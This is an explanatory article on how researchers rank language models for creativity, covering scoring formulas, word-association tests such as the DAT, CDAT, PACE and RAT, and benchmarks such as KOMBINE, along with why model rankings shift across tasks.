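# Comparing the creativity of language models across tasks, and why their rankings change

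## What is compared when models are ranked for creativity

Researchers compare the creativity of large language models by giving them the same open-ended tasks and scoring the answers for originality and fit to the task. They then rank the models by average score. This is a system-level comparison, in which a single answer affects a model's rank only through the model's average.

Model rankings often change with the task. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) had models connect and merge pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress. The current version of their benchmark, KOMBINE, covers 35 models, including several from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first at finding chains of facts that link the two things (51.4 out of 100) and at building analogies between them (63.1). OpenAI's GPT-5.6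 Sol came first at merging them into one new concept (64.8), while Claude Opus 4.6 came seventh (41.4). One team produced all these results in one study, so differences between research teams cannot explain the reversal.

### Novel and appropriate

Most researchers start from a definition of creativity that requires both originality and effectiveness. Psychologists had used this definition for decades before Runco and Jaeger summed it up in a 2012 article, *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. Other authors use "novelty" for originality, and "usefulness", "value", "quality" or "appropriateness" for effectiveness. Novelty is how far an answer departs from what is usual, and appropriateness is whether it meets the requirements of the task.

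A creative answer must be both original and good. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, point out that if quality did not count, strings of random words would rate as very creative, since hardly anyone has written them before. Conversely, "build a wall" is a good use for a brick, but it is a very common answer. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, give the examples of an airplane made of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal.

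The arithmetic has to respect this, and simple averaging does not. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for novelty and 0.3 for appropriateness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Averaging gives 0.55 and 0.50, so the odd but ill-fitting answer wins. Kim and Runco recommend a geometric mean, which with equal weights is the square root of the two scores multiplied together:

C = √(novelty × appropriateness)

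This gives 0.49 to the first answer and 0.50 to the second, which reverses their order. It also gives zero to any answer that scores zero on either part, which Kim and Runco call the veto. Plain multiplication has the same veto but compresses the scale, so an answer with 0.5 on both parts gets only 0.25. Some researchers add surprise as a third factor. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, multiplied it by novelty and usefulness, and KOMBINE also scores it.

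The definition does not specify the context or norm by which to judge creativity. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, observes that originality only makes sense relative to a context, meaning some group or history, and effectiveness only relative to a norm. In one of his examples, a crow named Betty built a tool to reach food, and the tool was new to her. In the other, Vincent van Gogh's paintings count as original against the whole history of art. Both are creative, but in such different senses that a single scale for the two would mean little. The definition also does not settle who does the judging, as Runco and Jaeger themselves pointed out.

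The same problem arises with language models. *Creative Priming* (2026) adapts the definition to them by measuring originality as a response's distance from a reference set of responses, which somebody has to choose. In the tasks that Hou and colleagues brought together, a mathematical solution is novel if it differs from the reference solutions, while one of the writing measures is based on how much of a text overlaps with the part of the training data that researchers can trace. Columns headed "novelty" in two tables may therefore measure departures from quite different things. I expect rankings to disagree somewhat for this reason alone.

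### Why the tasks carry requirements

Most comparisons use constrained generation tasks, which are open-ended tasks whose answers must meet stated requirements. If models were only asked to write something creative, one might return a sonnet and another a joke, and the scorer would end up comparing genres. One task in CreativityPrism asks models to write a story of at most five sentences that uses the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". Another sets a programming problem and forbids certain tools, such as a particular kind of loop.

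Giving every model the same requirement helps comparison in two ways. Differences in the answers come from the models, and scorers can check whether an answer meets the requirement, often with a short program that counts sentences, looks for required words, or runs code to see whether it works. Appropriateness, the vaguer half of the definition of creativity, becomes nearly a yes-or-no judgment, so scorers can concentrate on novelty among the answers that pass.

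The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes comparing models on Fermi problems, which are rough estimation puzzles such as working out the number of piano tuners in Chicago. These problems have a knowable answer and many ways to reach it. The scorer would collect many attempts from each model, discard those that miss the true figure by more than a factor of a hundred, and measure how varied the rest are.

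Some requirements are easier for a machine to check than others. A program can check whether a story contains the word "pump", but a reader has to judge whether it is in the style of a given novelist. Passing a check also shows only that the story meets the requirement, since a dull story can contain every required word.

### One good answer or many different ones

Suppose a researcher asks two models for a riddle twenty times each, starting a new conversation every time. The first model gives the same ingenious riddle every time, while the second gives twenty different riddles, most of them ordinary. The first model ranks higher if the researcher compares typical single answers, but the second ranks higher if the researcher compares the whole sets.

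*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes point creativity, which is producing a single response that connects distant concepts, from distributional creativity, which is producing distinct responses across repeated samples. A model can be strong in one without being strong in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on a test that asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, but its lists were much alike, and 39 of the 40 included the word "quasar".

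*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) defines diversity as the average difference between two answers drawn independently from the same model for the same prompt, which a researcher can estimate by sampling many such pairs. Diversity in this sense is separate from both novelty and quality. A model is diverse but not novel if its answers vary but are all common, and a model that always gives the same correct answer has quality without diversity.

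How much variety across a model's answers matters depends on the use. It matters little to an author who wants one good title, but a lot to a teacher whose thirty students all ask the same chatbot for a story idea. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, which discusses the models of 2024, reports that most benchmarks evaluate each answer in isolation and therefore never penalize a model for repeating itself.

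### Distances, judges and correlations

Three tools recur in nearly all of this work. Embedding distance puts a number on how far apart two words or texts are in meaning. A language model trained for the purpose turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

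distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the vector. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If "cat" is (0.9, 0.1), "dog" is (0.8, 0.3) and "tax" is (0.1, 0.9), the distance from cat to dog is about 0.03 and the distance from cat to tax is about 0.78. The method is cheap and needs no human reader. But it measures only how different words are, so random words score very well, and researchers have to pair it with a check on appropriateness.

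For qualities that no formula captures, such as whether a story hangs together, researchers use an AI judge, a language model that scores each answer on a set scale using written criteria. An AI judge can score thousands of answers in the time a human panel needs for a few dozen. But if the judge is biased toward one model's style, averaging over many answers does not remove the error, because the bias shifts every one of that model's scores in the same direction. Hou and colleagues therefore collected human judgments for each measure that relied on an AI judge and tested whether the judge agreed with them.

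Correlation measures how well two lists of scores agree. It ranges from +1, when both lists put the models in the same order, to −1, when one order is the reverse of the other. A correlation of 0 means that one order doesn't help predict the other. The made-up ranks below are for five models on four tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
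| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Correlation with task 1 | +1 | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |

These figures are Spearman rank correlations. To get one, take the difference between a model's two ranks, square it, add up the squares for all n models, and put the total Σd² into this formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For tasks 1 and 2, the squared rank differences add up to 4, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Pearson's r, the other common correlation measure, uses the scores themselves, so it also depends on how far apart the models' scores are.

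Tasks 1 and 2 rank the models similarly but have different winners. A high correlation describes the whole ranking and doesn't guarantee that the same model comes first. The leader also changes between the KOMBINE tasks, although their scores correlate at between 0.54 and 0.71. A high correlation is also weaker evidence when few models are compared. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and eight of those correlate with the task 1 order at 0.8 or higher, so two unrelated tasks would look at least this similar about one time in 15.

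### An early ranking by human readers

Few comparisons of models as creative writers existed when Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) compared models on a single prompt in *A Confederacy of Models*. The models had to write in the style of John Kennedy Toole, giving an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams chose this odd premise so that no model could have a similar story in its training data.

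"A Confederacy of Models" compared five stories from each of 12 models with one story from each of five creative writing students. Ten other creative writing students rated the stories without knowing which were written by machines. Each rater read 13 stories, one per model and one by a human, so that no model would gain an advantage from more lenient raters. The rubric had ten items worth ten points each. Four covered general craft, one covered originality, and five covered the prompt's specific requirements, such as John Kennedy Toole's style and a dark sense of humor.

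Commercial models generally scored higher than open ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 80.2 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude 1.2 scored 74.4. The human writers came third with 70.1, just ahead of Microsoft's Bing Chat with 69.5. The open models ranged from 32.1 for Alpaca to 60.0 for Koala. The exception among the commercial models was Google's Bard, which scored 48.2 and finished behind three open models.

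The ranking depended heavily on the rubric. GPT-4 had the best average on eight of the ten items, but the humans beat every model on originality (8.0, against 7.6 for GPT-4), and Claude came first on humor. Originality counted for a tenth of the total score. A researcher who cared mainly about novelty could have ranked the humans first from the same ratings.

The evidence is also thin. Each model received only ten ratings, and a significance test on overall scores found no significant difference between the human writers and the six best models. The two ratings of each story correlated at 0.58, which is reasonable agreement for a matter of taste but leaves plenty of room for chance. Bing's filter deleted most of its stories before they were finished, and the researchers needed more than 100 attempts to get five. At about the same time, another team compared models' stories with stories from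 the *New Yorker* and found the humans clearly ahead. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams attribute the different result mainly to that study's stronger writers, who had also chosen their own plots, which the models then had to follow.

The gap between commercial and open models depends on when they are compared. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ranked 83 models and found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were close behind the leaders.

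To compare the creativity of language models, researchers must first choose the tasks, because these determine what counts as an appropriate answer. They then score the answers and choose a rule for turning the scores into a ranking. Once they have a ranking, they can test whether it holds on other tasks. Only then does it make sense to ask why a model that leads on one task trails on another.

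## Word-association tests

In the shortest constrained generation tasks, a model answers with single words. Psychologists invented most of these tests for people, on the theory that creative people link remote ideas more easily. The tests are cheap because a program can score them. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, gave four of them to 55 models for about $150.

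The four word-association tests are the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the Conditional DAT (CDAT), the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) and the Remote Associates Test (RAT). In the DAT, CDAT and PACE, a model produces many words and scores higher the further apart they are in meaning. These three test what psychologists call divergent thinking, which means coming up with many different answers to an open question. The RAT tests convergent thinking, which means finding the one answer that fits several clues.

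### Ten unrelated nouns: the DAT

*Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DAT as a quick test for people. Participants name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, in every sense of each word. Researchers give models nearly the same prompt and usually add a few rules, such as a ban on proper names. One sample answer is "ocean, mathematics, hammer, justice, molecule, symphony, volcano, laughter, friction, taxonomy". The scorer keeps only the first seven valid words, here "ocean" to "volcano", so that an answer with a misspelling or two can still be scored.

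The score is the average embedding distance between the words, times 100:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

Here n is the number of words, and each term in the sum is the distance between two of them. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the divisor is n(n − 1). Seven words make 21 pairs.

Suppose an answer has just three words, with made-up cosines of 0.10 for violin and tomato, 0.07 for violin and ticket, and 0.04 for tomato and ticket. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.96, and their average times 100 is a score of 93. If "cello" replaces "ticket" and has a cosine of 0.75 with violin and 0.08 with tomato, the distances become 0.90, 0.25 and 0.92, and the score drops to 69. In a full answer, which has 21 pairs, one such close pair lowers the score by only about three points.

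Olson and colleagues tested 8,914 people, who averaged about 78 and commonly scored between 65 and 90. The list "arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scored 50, while "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95. Seven words cannot score above 100 × 7/6, or about 117, because seven vectors cannot all point in opposite directions. Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum, since a cosine can go as low as −1, but only a list of two words could reach it.

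The DAT has moderate support as a test of people. Participants who took it twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.73). High scorers also did better at thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects, the most common test of divergent thinking. DAT scores had a correlation of 0.32 with originality on that test in two samples, and 0.50 among participants who followed the instructions most closely. But scores on the unusual-uses test correlate only weakly with self-reported creative achievement, at about 0.2 in meta-analyses cited by Schapiro and colleagues.

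### Random nouns outscore the models

The DAT doesn't require the words to suit anything, so it measures novelty without appropriateness. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle showed how much this matters for language models in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (January 2026). They gave the DAT to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 500 answers from each model at up to three temperatures (settings that make a model's choice of words more or less random). For comparison, a program drew 500 lists of ten random nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary.

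No model family scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. When Nakajima and colleagues told the models to maximize their DAT score, without explaining how the scoring works, most families scored higher than they had with the ordinary prompt.

These results use Sentence-BERT, an embedding model for whole sentences. Most DAT studies use GloVe, an older set of word vectors based on which words occur near one another on web pages. GloVe tends to exaggerate the distance between rare words, so a model can gain points with obscure vocabulary. Sentence-BERT is less prone to this, although the two methods gave fairly similar rankings of the 15 models, with a correlation of 0.73. Random words also score well without Sentence-BERT. In a 2023 comparison by Honghua Chen and Nai Ding, cited by Nakajima and colleagues, random nouns generally came first, ahead of GPT-4.

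Random nouns do well because drawing words blindly from a dictionary involves no associations to resist, whereas people and language models both drift from one word to a related one. A high score is some evidence that a person can break away from those associations, since people cannot easily sample a dictionary in their heads. It is weaker evidence for a machine, because a few lines of code can pick words at random. Nakajima and colleagues conclude that the DAT is not a valid measure of creativity in language models.

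### Staying close to a cue: the CDAT

Nakajima and colleagues proposed the CDAT as a remedy. The prompt is the same as the DAT's, except that every noun must also relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship, inclusion". Each model responded to 539 cues.

The CDAT has two scores. Novelty uses the DAT formula unchanged. Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue c:

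Appropriateness = (100 / n) × Σ (1 + cos(c, wᵢ))

A word unrelated to the cue has a cosine near 0 and contributes about 100, while a word with a cosine of 0.4 contributes 140.

Nakajima and colleagues use appropriateness as a filter, then rank the remaining models by novelty alone. A model stays in the ranking only if its appropriateness across all cues is significantly higher than that of random nouns, at the strict 0.001 level, so random lists can no longer win.

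The gate is easy to pass, however. With about 500 lists on each side, a gap of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation is enough, while the gap between random nouns and human answers was 3.6 standard deviations. All 15 models passed at every temperature, so the gate had no effect on their ranking. It had some effect when Schapiro and colleagues gave the CDAT, with 50 cues, to a larger group that included weaker models and higher temperatures. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, for example, failed at every temperature.

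Nakajima and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally scored higher on novelty, while larger ones, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, tended to stay closer to the cue. No model family came first on both scores. In a comparison with 11 volunteers, the smaller models were closer to people on novelty, and many of the larger ones stayed closer to the cue than people did. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that scale and post-training push models toward safe, predictable answers, but they stress that their evidence is only correlational.

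The pattern does not hold for every later model. Schapiro and colleagues published CDAT scores for several of OpenAI's model families:

| Model | Novelty | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 144.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 138.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.8 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.0 | 143.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 63.1 | 148.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 143.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.5 | 145.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63.2 | 147.6 |

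In the GPT-4o family, the smaller model gives more novel associations, but in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 families, the smallest model gives the associations closest to the cue. The finding about size therefore describes certain models from 2022 to 2025 and may not hold for new ones.

Novelty and appropriateness trade off throughout the table, partly because words that all lie close to the cue also lie close to one another. If n words have an average cosine of a with the cue, where a is positive, their novelty cannot exceed 100 × n(1 − a²) / (n − 1). For seven words, that limit is 22 when a is 0.9 and 98 when a is 0.4, a typical value for these models. The models score far below 98, so the geometry leaves plenty of room for one model to beat another on both measures.

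The CDAT ranking is fairly robust to the choice of embedding. Nakajima and colleagues scored the same answers with GloVe, Sentence-BERT and fastText, another set of word vectors, and the correlations between the three novelty rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. The ranking from BERT, the model from which Sentence-BERT derives, did not correlate significantly with any of the others. They attribute this to BERT's vectors bunching together in a few directions, which makes cosines hard to compare.

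### Chains of associations: PACE

The DAT prompt tells the model to choose words that are far apart in meaning. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) introduced PACE, which asks the model to associate freely without mentioning distance. The scorer then measures how far apart the resulting words are.

In a PACE run, the model first gets a seed word, such as "rock", and names three words it associates with it. For each of these, in a separate prompt, it then builds a chain of 20 words, in which each new word must relate only to the word just before it. The model also gives a brief reason for every link, which helps it follow the rules. One chain from "rock" began "stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time, clock, alarm, fire" and later included "tobacco", "tree" and "dog" before reaching "shirt". Qiu and Hu used 110 seed words, five from each of 22 subjects such as kinship,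 animals and law.

The score of a chain rises when each word is far from all the words before it. For a chain of L words:

PACE = 1/(L − 1) × Σ (average distance of word i from words 1 to i − 1), summed over i = 2 to L

Suppose a chain has three words, "rock", "stone" and "beach", with distances of 0.3 between rock and stone, 0.7 between rock and beach, and 0.6 between stone and beach. The second word's average distance from the words before it is 0.3, and the third word's is 0.65, the average of 0.7 and 0.6. The chain's score is the average of 0.3 and 0.65, which is 0.475. A model's final score is the average over its chains and seeds.

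Every link in a PACE chain must make sense, a requirement the DAT lacks. The formula does not check this, so a model that jumped to an unrelated word at every step would score very well unless someone read the chains and threw out the bad ones.

Qiu and Hu compared the PACE ranking of 30 models with their ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rank correlation was 0.74 for votes on creative writing and 0.66 for votes on all prompts. Qiu and Hu take this difference as a sign that PACE captures creativity better than it captures general performance. But the difference is small for 30 models, and Schapiro and colleagues found that Arena's creative-writing and overall scores correlate at 0.98.

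The correlation also depends on how researchers set up PACE. It falls from 0.74 to 0.53 with GloVe, and to 0.58 with chains of five words. Qiu and Hu chose chains of 20 words to match earlier human data, and that length also gave the highest correlation of those they tried.

Four leading models of early 2025 scored about as high as a representative group of American adults, and professional actors scored higher than both. Scores varied far more among people than among models. Human chains ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, while no model chain fell below 0.69.

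### One word that links three: the RAT

In the RAT, a person or model sees three words and has to name the one word that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". The original test dates from the 1960s, and researchers now mostly draw on a standard set of 144 items that came out in 2003. In *The Risky Side of Creativity*, for example, human participants got 30 of these items and had 15 seconds for each. The scoring needs no embeddings:

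RAT = 100 × correct answers / number of items

Schapiro and colleagues also used 30 items, each worth 3.3 points. A dozen of their models answered 28 or 29 correctly, including GPT-4 Turbo from 2023 or 2024, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test cannot separate these leaders, since one lucky answer would change their order. Models may also have memorized answers to such a well-known set. Qiu and Hu cite a study in which GPT-3 copied answers to another creativity test from psychology journals and test manuals.

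### Do the scores predict creative work?

Researchers can check whether a test measures anything useful by seeing whether models that do well on it also do well at larger creative tasks. In the most extensive check so far, Schapiro and colleagues compared all four tests with other benchmarks. They published the study in May 2026 and revised it in November under a new title, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* The revised version covers seven benchmarks. Arena's creative-writing votes, EQ-Bench and the Mazur story benchmark rank models for creative writing. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure how varied a model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. KOMBINE covers connecting and merging unrelated things, and LiveIdeaBench covers scientific ideas.

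Schapiro and colleagues calculated two figures for each pairing of a test with a benchmark. The first, validity, is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. It can mislead because strong models do well at almost everything, so even a spelling quiz might correlate with story writing. The second, specificity, removes the part of the benchmark score explained by general capability, which they measure with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

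The calculation has three steps. A straight-line fit predicts each model's benchmark score from its MMLU-Pro score. Subtracting the prediction from the actual score leaves a residual, which is positive if the model writes better than its exam result would suggest. Specificity is the correlation between the test scores and these residuals. With v for validity, a for the test's correlation with MMLU-Pro and R for the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro, it works out as:

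specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

Arena's creative-writing scores correlate with MMLU-Pro at 0.87. A test's specificity is its correlation with the part of the Arena scores that MMLU-Pro doesn't predict. A test with a validity of 0.60 on Arena would have a specificity of only 0.16 if it correlated with MMLU-Pro at 0.60. If it correlated with MMLU-Pro at 0.30, its specificity would be 0.69, so it would add a lot that MMLU-Pro misses.

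The table lists validity and then specificity, with statistically significant figures in bold. The number in brackets is how many models the validity figure is based on. Specificity is often based on fewer models because some have no MMLU-Pro score.

| Benchmark | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena creative writing (54) | **0.49** → **0.39** | 0.00 → 0.01 | **0.71** → **0.41** | **0.62** → 0.15 |
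| EQ-Bench creative writing (35) | **0.76** → **0.53** | 0.04 → 0.01 | **0.71** → 0.30 | **0.44** → 0.08 |
| Mazur stories (21) | **0.61** → **0.68** | 0.29 → 0.39 | **0.76** → **0.52** | **0.51** → 0.28 |
| Hivemind (25) | 0.30 → −0.01 | 0.25 → 0.31 | −0.05 → 0.07 | −0.24 → −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench (27) | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.17 | −0.02 → −0.01 |
| KOMBINE (20) | **0.69** → 0.32 | −0.06 → −0.26 | **0.70** → 0.22 | **0.58** → 0.14 |
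| LiveIdeaBench (28) | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.05 → −0.04 | **0.44** → 0.28 | 0.23 → 0.07 |

The DAT is the only test that predicts all three creative-writing rankings both before and after controlling for general capability. PACE has high raw correlations with writing but no longer predicts one of the three rankings after the control. The RAT no longer predicts any of them, so its link to writing seems to come mostly from general capability. On KOMBINE, every significant correlation disappears after the control, although only 18 models remain at that point.

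The CDAT fits the standard definition of creativity better than the DAT does, but it predicts nothing in the table. One reason may be that it ranks models only by their novelty scores and uses appropriateness only as a pass-or-fail gate. The appropriateness score correlates with Arena's creative-writing scores at 0.50, and at 0.33 after the control.

The DAT figures in the table average three embeddings (GloVe, fastText and Sentence-BERT). With GloVe alone, the usual choice, the DAT still correlates with all three writing rankings, but only its correlation with the Mazur benchmark is significant after controlling for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of general capability. Arena's creative-writing scores are almost the same as its overall scores, so whatever the DAT predicts there beyond MMLU-Pro may just be what makes people prefer a chatbot. If Arena's overall score replaced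 MMLU-Pro as the control, even a test that matched the creative-writing ranking perfectly could have a specificity of only 0.20. The EQ-Bench and Mazur results are stronger evidence because those benchmarks correlate less with Arena's overall scores (0.83 and 0.79).

The blanks in the table are also weak evidence. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 between the DAT and Hivemind is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. For scientific ideas, Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only correlations of about 0.56 or more.

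Some findings also changed between the two versions of the study. The CDAT was the best predictor of divergent thinking in May but predicted nothing in November. PACE's link to creative writing disappeared after the control in May, while in November PACE kept two of its three links. The May version also introduced a hybrid of the DAT and the RAT, which predicted scientific ideas with a validity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.50, but the revised results cover only the existing tests. Any single result in such a table is therefore provisional.

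### The same good list every time

No test in the table significantly predicts how varied a model's answers are, not even the DAT, in which the goal is to produce words that differ from one another. A DAT score measures variety within one list, and a model can produce the same high-scoring list again and again.

GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1.0, and in all 40 at 2.0, where word choice should be much more random. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came fifth, included "justice" in every list at all three temperatures. Cohere's Command R+ came fourteenth, but its lists were much more varied. No word appeared in more than seven of its 40 lists, and at a temperature of 1.0 they contained 351 different words out of a possible 400, against 98 for GPT-5.4.

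Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern jagged creativity, in which a model has strong point creativity but weak distributional creativity, or the reverse. They expect the two to rise together in people. In five open-weight models, post-training raised the average DAT score but cut the number of different words by about two-thirds.

Repetition also makes it less clear what a high score means. A model might reach it by recalling a memorized list, by following an internal procedure for picking distant words, or through a general ability to make remote associations. Schapiro and colleagues point out that only the general ability should carry over to other creative work.

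### How a test open to gaming can still predict

Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a simple program that gets high scores on the DAT. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to the words it has already chosen, until it has enough words. The program averaged 94.1 points over 120 runs, compared with 81.1 for the 55 language models.

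This program gets the best score on the test but cannot write a sentence, so it is unclear how the test could measure anything about creative writing.

The correlation describes a group of 55 language models, in which those that name more distant words tend to write better. The program was not in that group. A vocabulary test can similarly predict how well children read, because they mostly acquire words by reading and listening, but a printed dictionary contains more words than any child knows and cannot read. The training that gives language models a wide vocabulary and loose associations may also improve their prose, but nobody has yet shown what the shared cause is.

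A single entrant that reaches its DAT score by a different method can make DAT scores a poor predictor of writing scores. In a small invented example, five models have DAT scores of 78, 80, 82, 85 and 88, and writing scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives a correlation of 0.99. Adding the greedy program, with a DAT score of 94 and a writing score of 0, lowers the correlation to −0.21.

The finding of Nakajima and colleagues fits this account, since random nouns also get a high DAT score without any writing ability. Their result shows that a high score does not prove creativity, but the results of Schapiro and colleagues show that the score is still informative when comparing ordinary language models.

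The main danger is that a developer could train a model on the DAT or something close to it. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of what would happen. It compares two ways of making six open-weight models more divergent. The first, activation steering, adds a fixed adjustment, derived from the model's own best and worst DAT answers, to its internal signals while it writes. The second, a new method also called CreativityNeuro, strengthens the weights that matter more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise".

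CreativityNeuro and activation steering did equally well on the DAT, both bringing the models to about the 94th percentile of human scores. The team then had 720 people rate the models' unusual uses for objects and their ideas for game-show challenges. The models altered with CreativityNeuro gave more original answers on both tasks, by an average of 0.36 and 0.40 standard deviations, though their unusual uses became less useful. Activation steering did not reliably improve results on either task. Two models can therefore have the same DAT score, and similar gains on it, while only one has become more original on other tasks.

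A DAT ranking is therefore most trustworthy when no developer has had a reason to optimize for the test. As these tests become better known, researchers will have to recheck whether scores still correlate with writing, because a correlation found in 2026 may not hold for later models.

### What each test is fit for, and what to report with it

The DAT is a reasonable first screen for creative writing when a researcher has dozens of ordinary chat models and little money. It is a poor basis for claiming that a model is creative, or more creative than people. PACE can serve a similar purpose, but it partly measures general capability, so a PACE ranking should include each model's MMLU-Pro score or an equivalent. The CDAT shows how a model trades variety against relevance when it has to stick to a topic, but there is no good evidence yet that a high score predicts anything broader. The RAT can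 show whether a small model has the vocabulary to make convergent links, but it no longer separates the strongest models.

None of the four tests replaces measuring how much a model repeats itself. For the DAT, this takes almost no extra work because the researcher already has 40 or more lists per model and only needs to count the different words and find the most frequent one.

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, ran the DAT 100 times on each of 14 models and converted the scores to human percentiles. GPT-4.5's 100 answers averaged the 75th percentile, but six of them fell below the human average. A researcher who ran each model only once could easily have ranked GPT-4.5 below a weaker model.

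The wording of the prompt can change a ranking too. Haase and colleagues used two prompts that were identical except that one named the Divergent Association Task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 49th percentile without the name and the 78th with it, and rose from seventh place to fourth. The top-ranked model changed from xAI's Grok beta to Meta's Llama 3.3. Naming the test helped most models, but a small distilled version of DeepSeek R1 did worse.

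A report of any of these tests should give the exact prompt, the date and version of each model, the temperature, the number of runs and the spread of scores across them. For the DAT, CDAT and PACE, it should also name the embedding and show whether the ranking holds with a second one. A DAT score should appear beside the score of random nouns from the same embedding, because readers otherwise cannot tell that 85 might be worse than chance. For the CDAT, Nakajima and colleagues recommend publishing how many models pass the gate, the novelty score with its margin of error, and each model's position on both novelty and appropriateness. For PACE, the researcher should give the chain length and check a sample of the links by hand. For the RAT, it is most important to report the number of items and to include some new ones that cannot have been in the training data.

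## Connecting and merging unrelated things

KOMBINE requires a model to state how things connect, whereas a word-association test only shows which words the model puts together. Scorers can therefore check whether the connection holds, so appropriateness counts for much more in the KOMBINE score than in the DAT or PACE.

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, first posted in September 2025, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on an artificial network and had them find paths between two points, with some links compulsory and others forbidden. Larger models did better, but at every size there was a trade-off between finding novel paths and meeting the requirements. The October 2026 version, published under a new title, introduces the KOMBINE benchmark and is the only version that ranks commercial models.

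### Three tasks

Schapiro and colleagues took 283 well-known things, including bread, chess, Franz Kafka and black holes, from Wikidata, a free database of linked facts. Each model gets random pairs from different subjects, so there is usually no standard connection to recall.

In the association task, the model links the two things through a chain of facts. A simple chain from photosynthesis to bread would be that photosynthesis produces sugar, sugar feeds yeast, and yeast raises bread. The prompt calls for as many different chains as possible, with a preference for distant subjects and uncommon facts.

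In the analogy task, the model writes two chains, one starting from each thing, that use the same relations in the same order. For democracy and banking, one matched link could be that democracy allocates votes and banking allocates credit. The model then takes something that exists in only one domain and invents its counterpart in the other. For this pair, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 invented "vote insurance", which protects the ballot, takes effect when an election is annulled, and prevents voter boycotts. This seems to be the counterpart of deposit insurance, with voter boycotts corresponding to bank runs.

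In the blending task, the model merges the two things into one new concept. It first names an abstract structure they share, then lists the new concept's features. At least one feature must draw on both things, and at least one must be true of neither alone. The prompt gives the example of a cyborg, a blend of an organism and a machine. Their shared structure is a system whose parts can fail and be replaced. The cyborg's self-regulation draws on both, since organisms regulate themselves through body chemistry and machines through feedback. The new feature is that a cyborg can swap parts without waiting to heal.

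### How the scoring works

Every answer must first pass a yes-or-no check for usefulness. Every fact in an association must be true. An analogy also needs matching relations in its two chains, and a blend needs a shared structure that fits both things. An answer that fails scores zero on every dimension, however original it is.

Surprise is a distance between embeddings. For an association, it is the average distance between neighboring things in the chain. For an analogy, it is the distance between things in matching positions. For a blend, it is the distance between the shared structure and the two original things.

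Originality measures how far a model's added material is from what the other models added for the same pair. The scorer averages the distances to the five closest items in the pool of answers, so a model's originality score depends on which other models are in the comparison.

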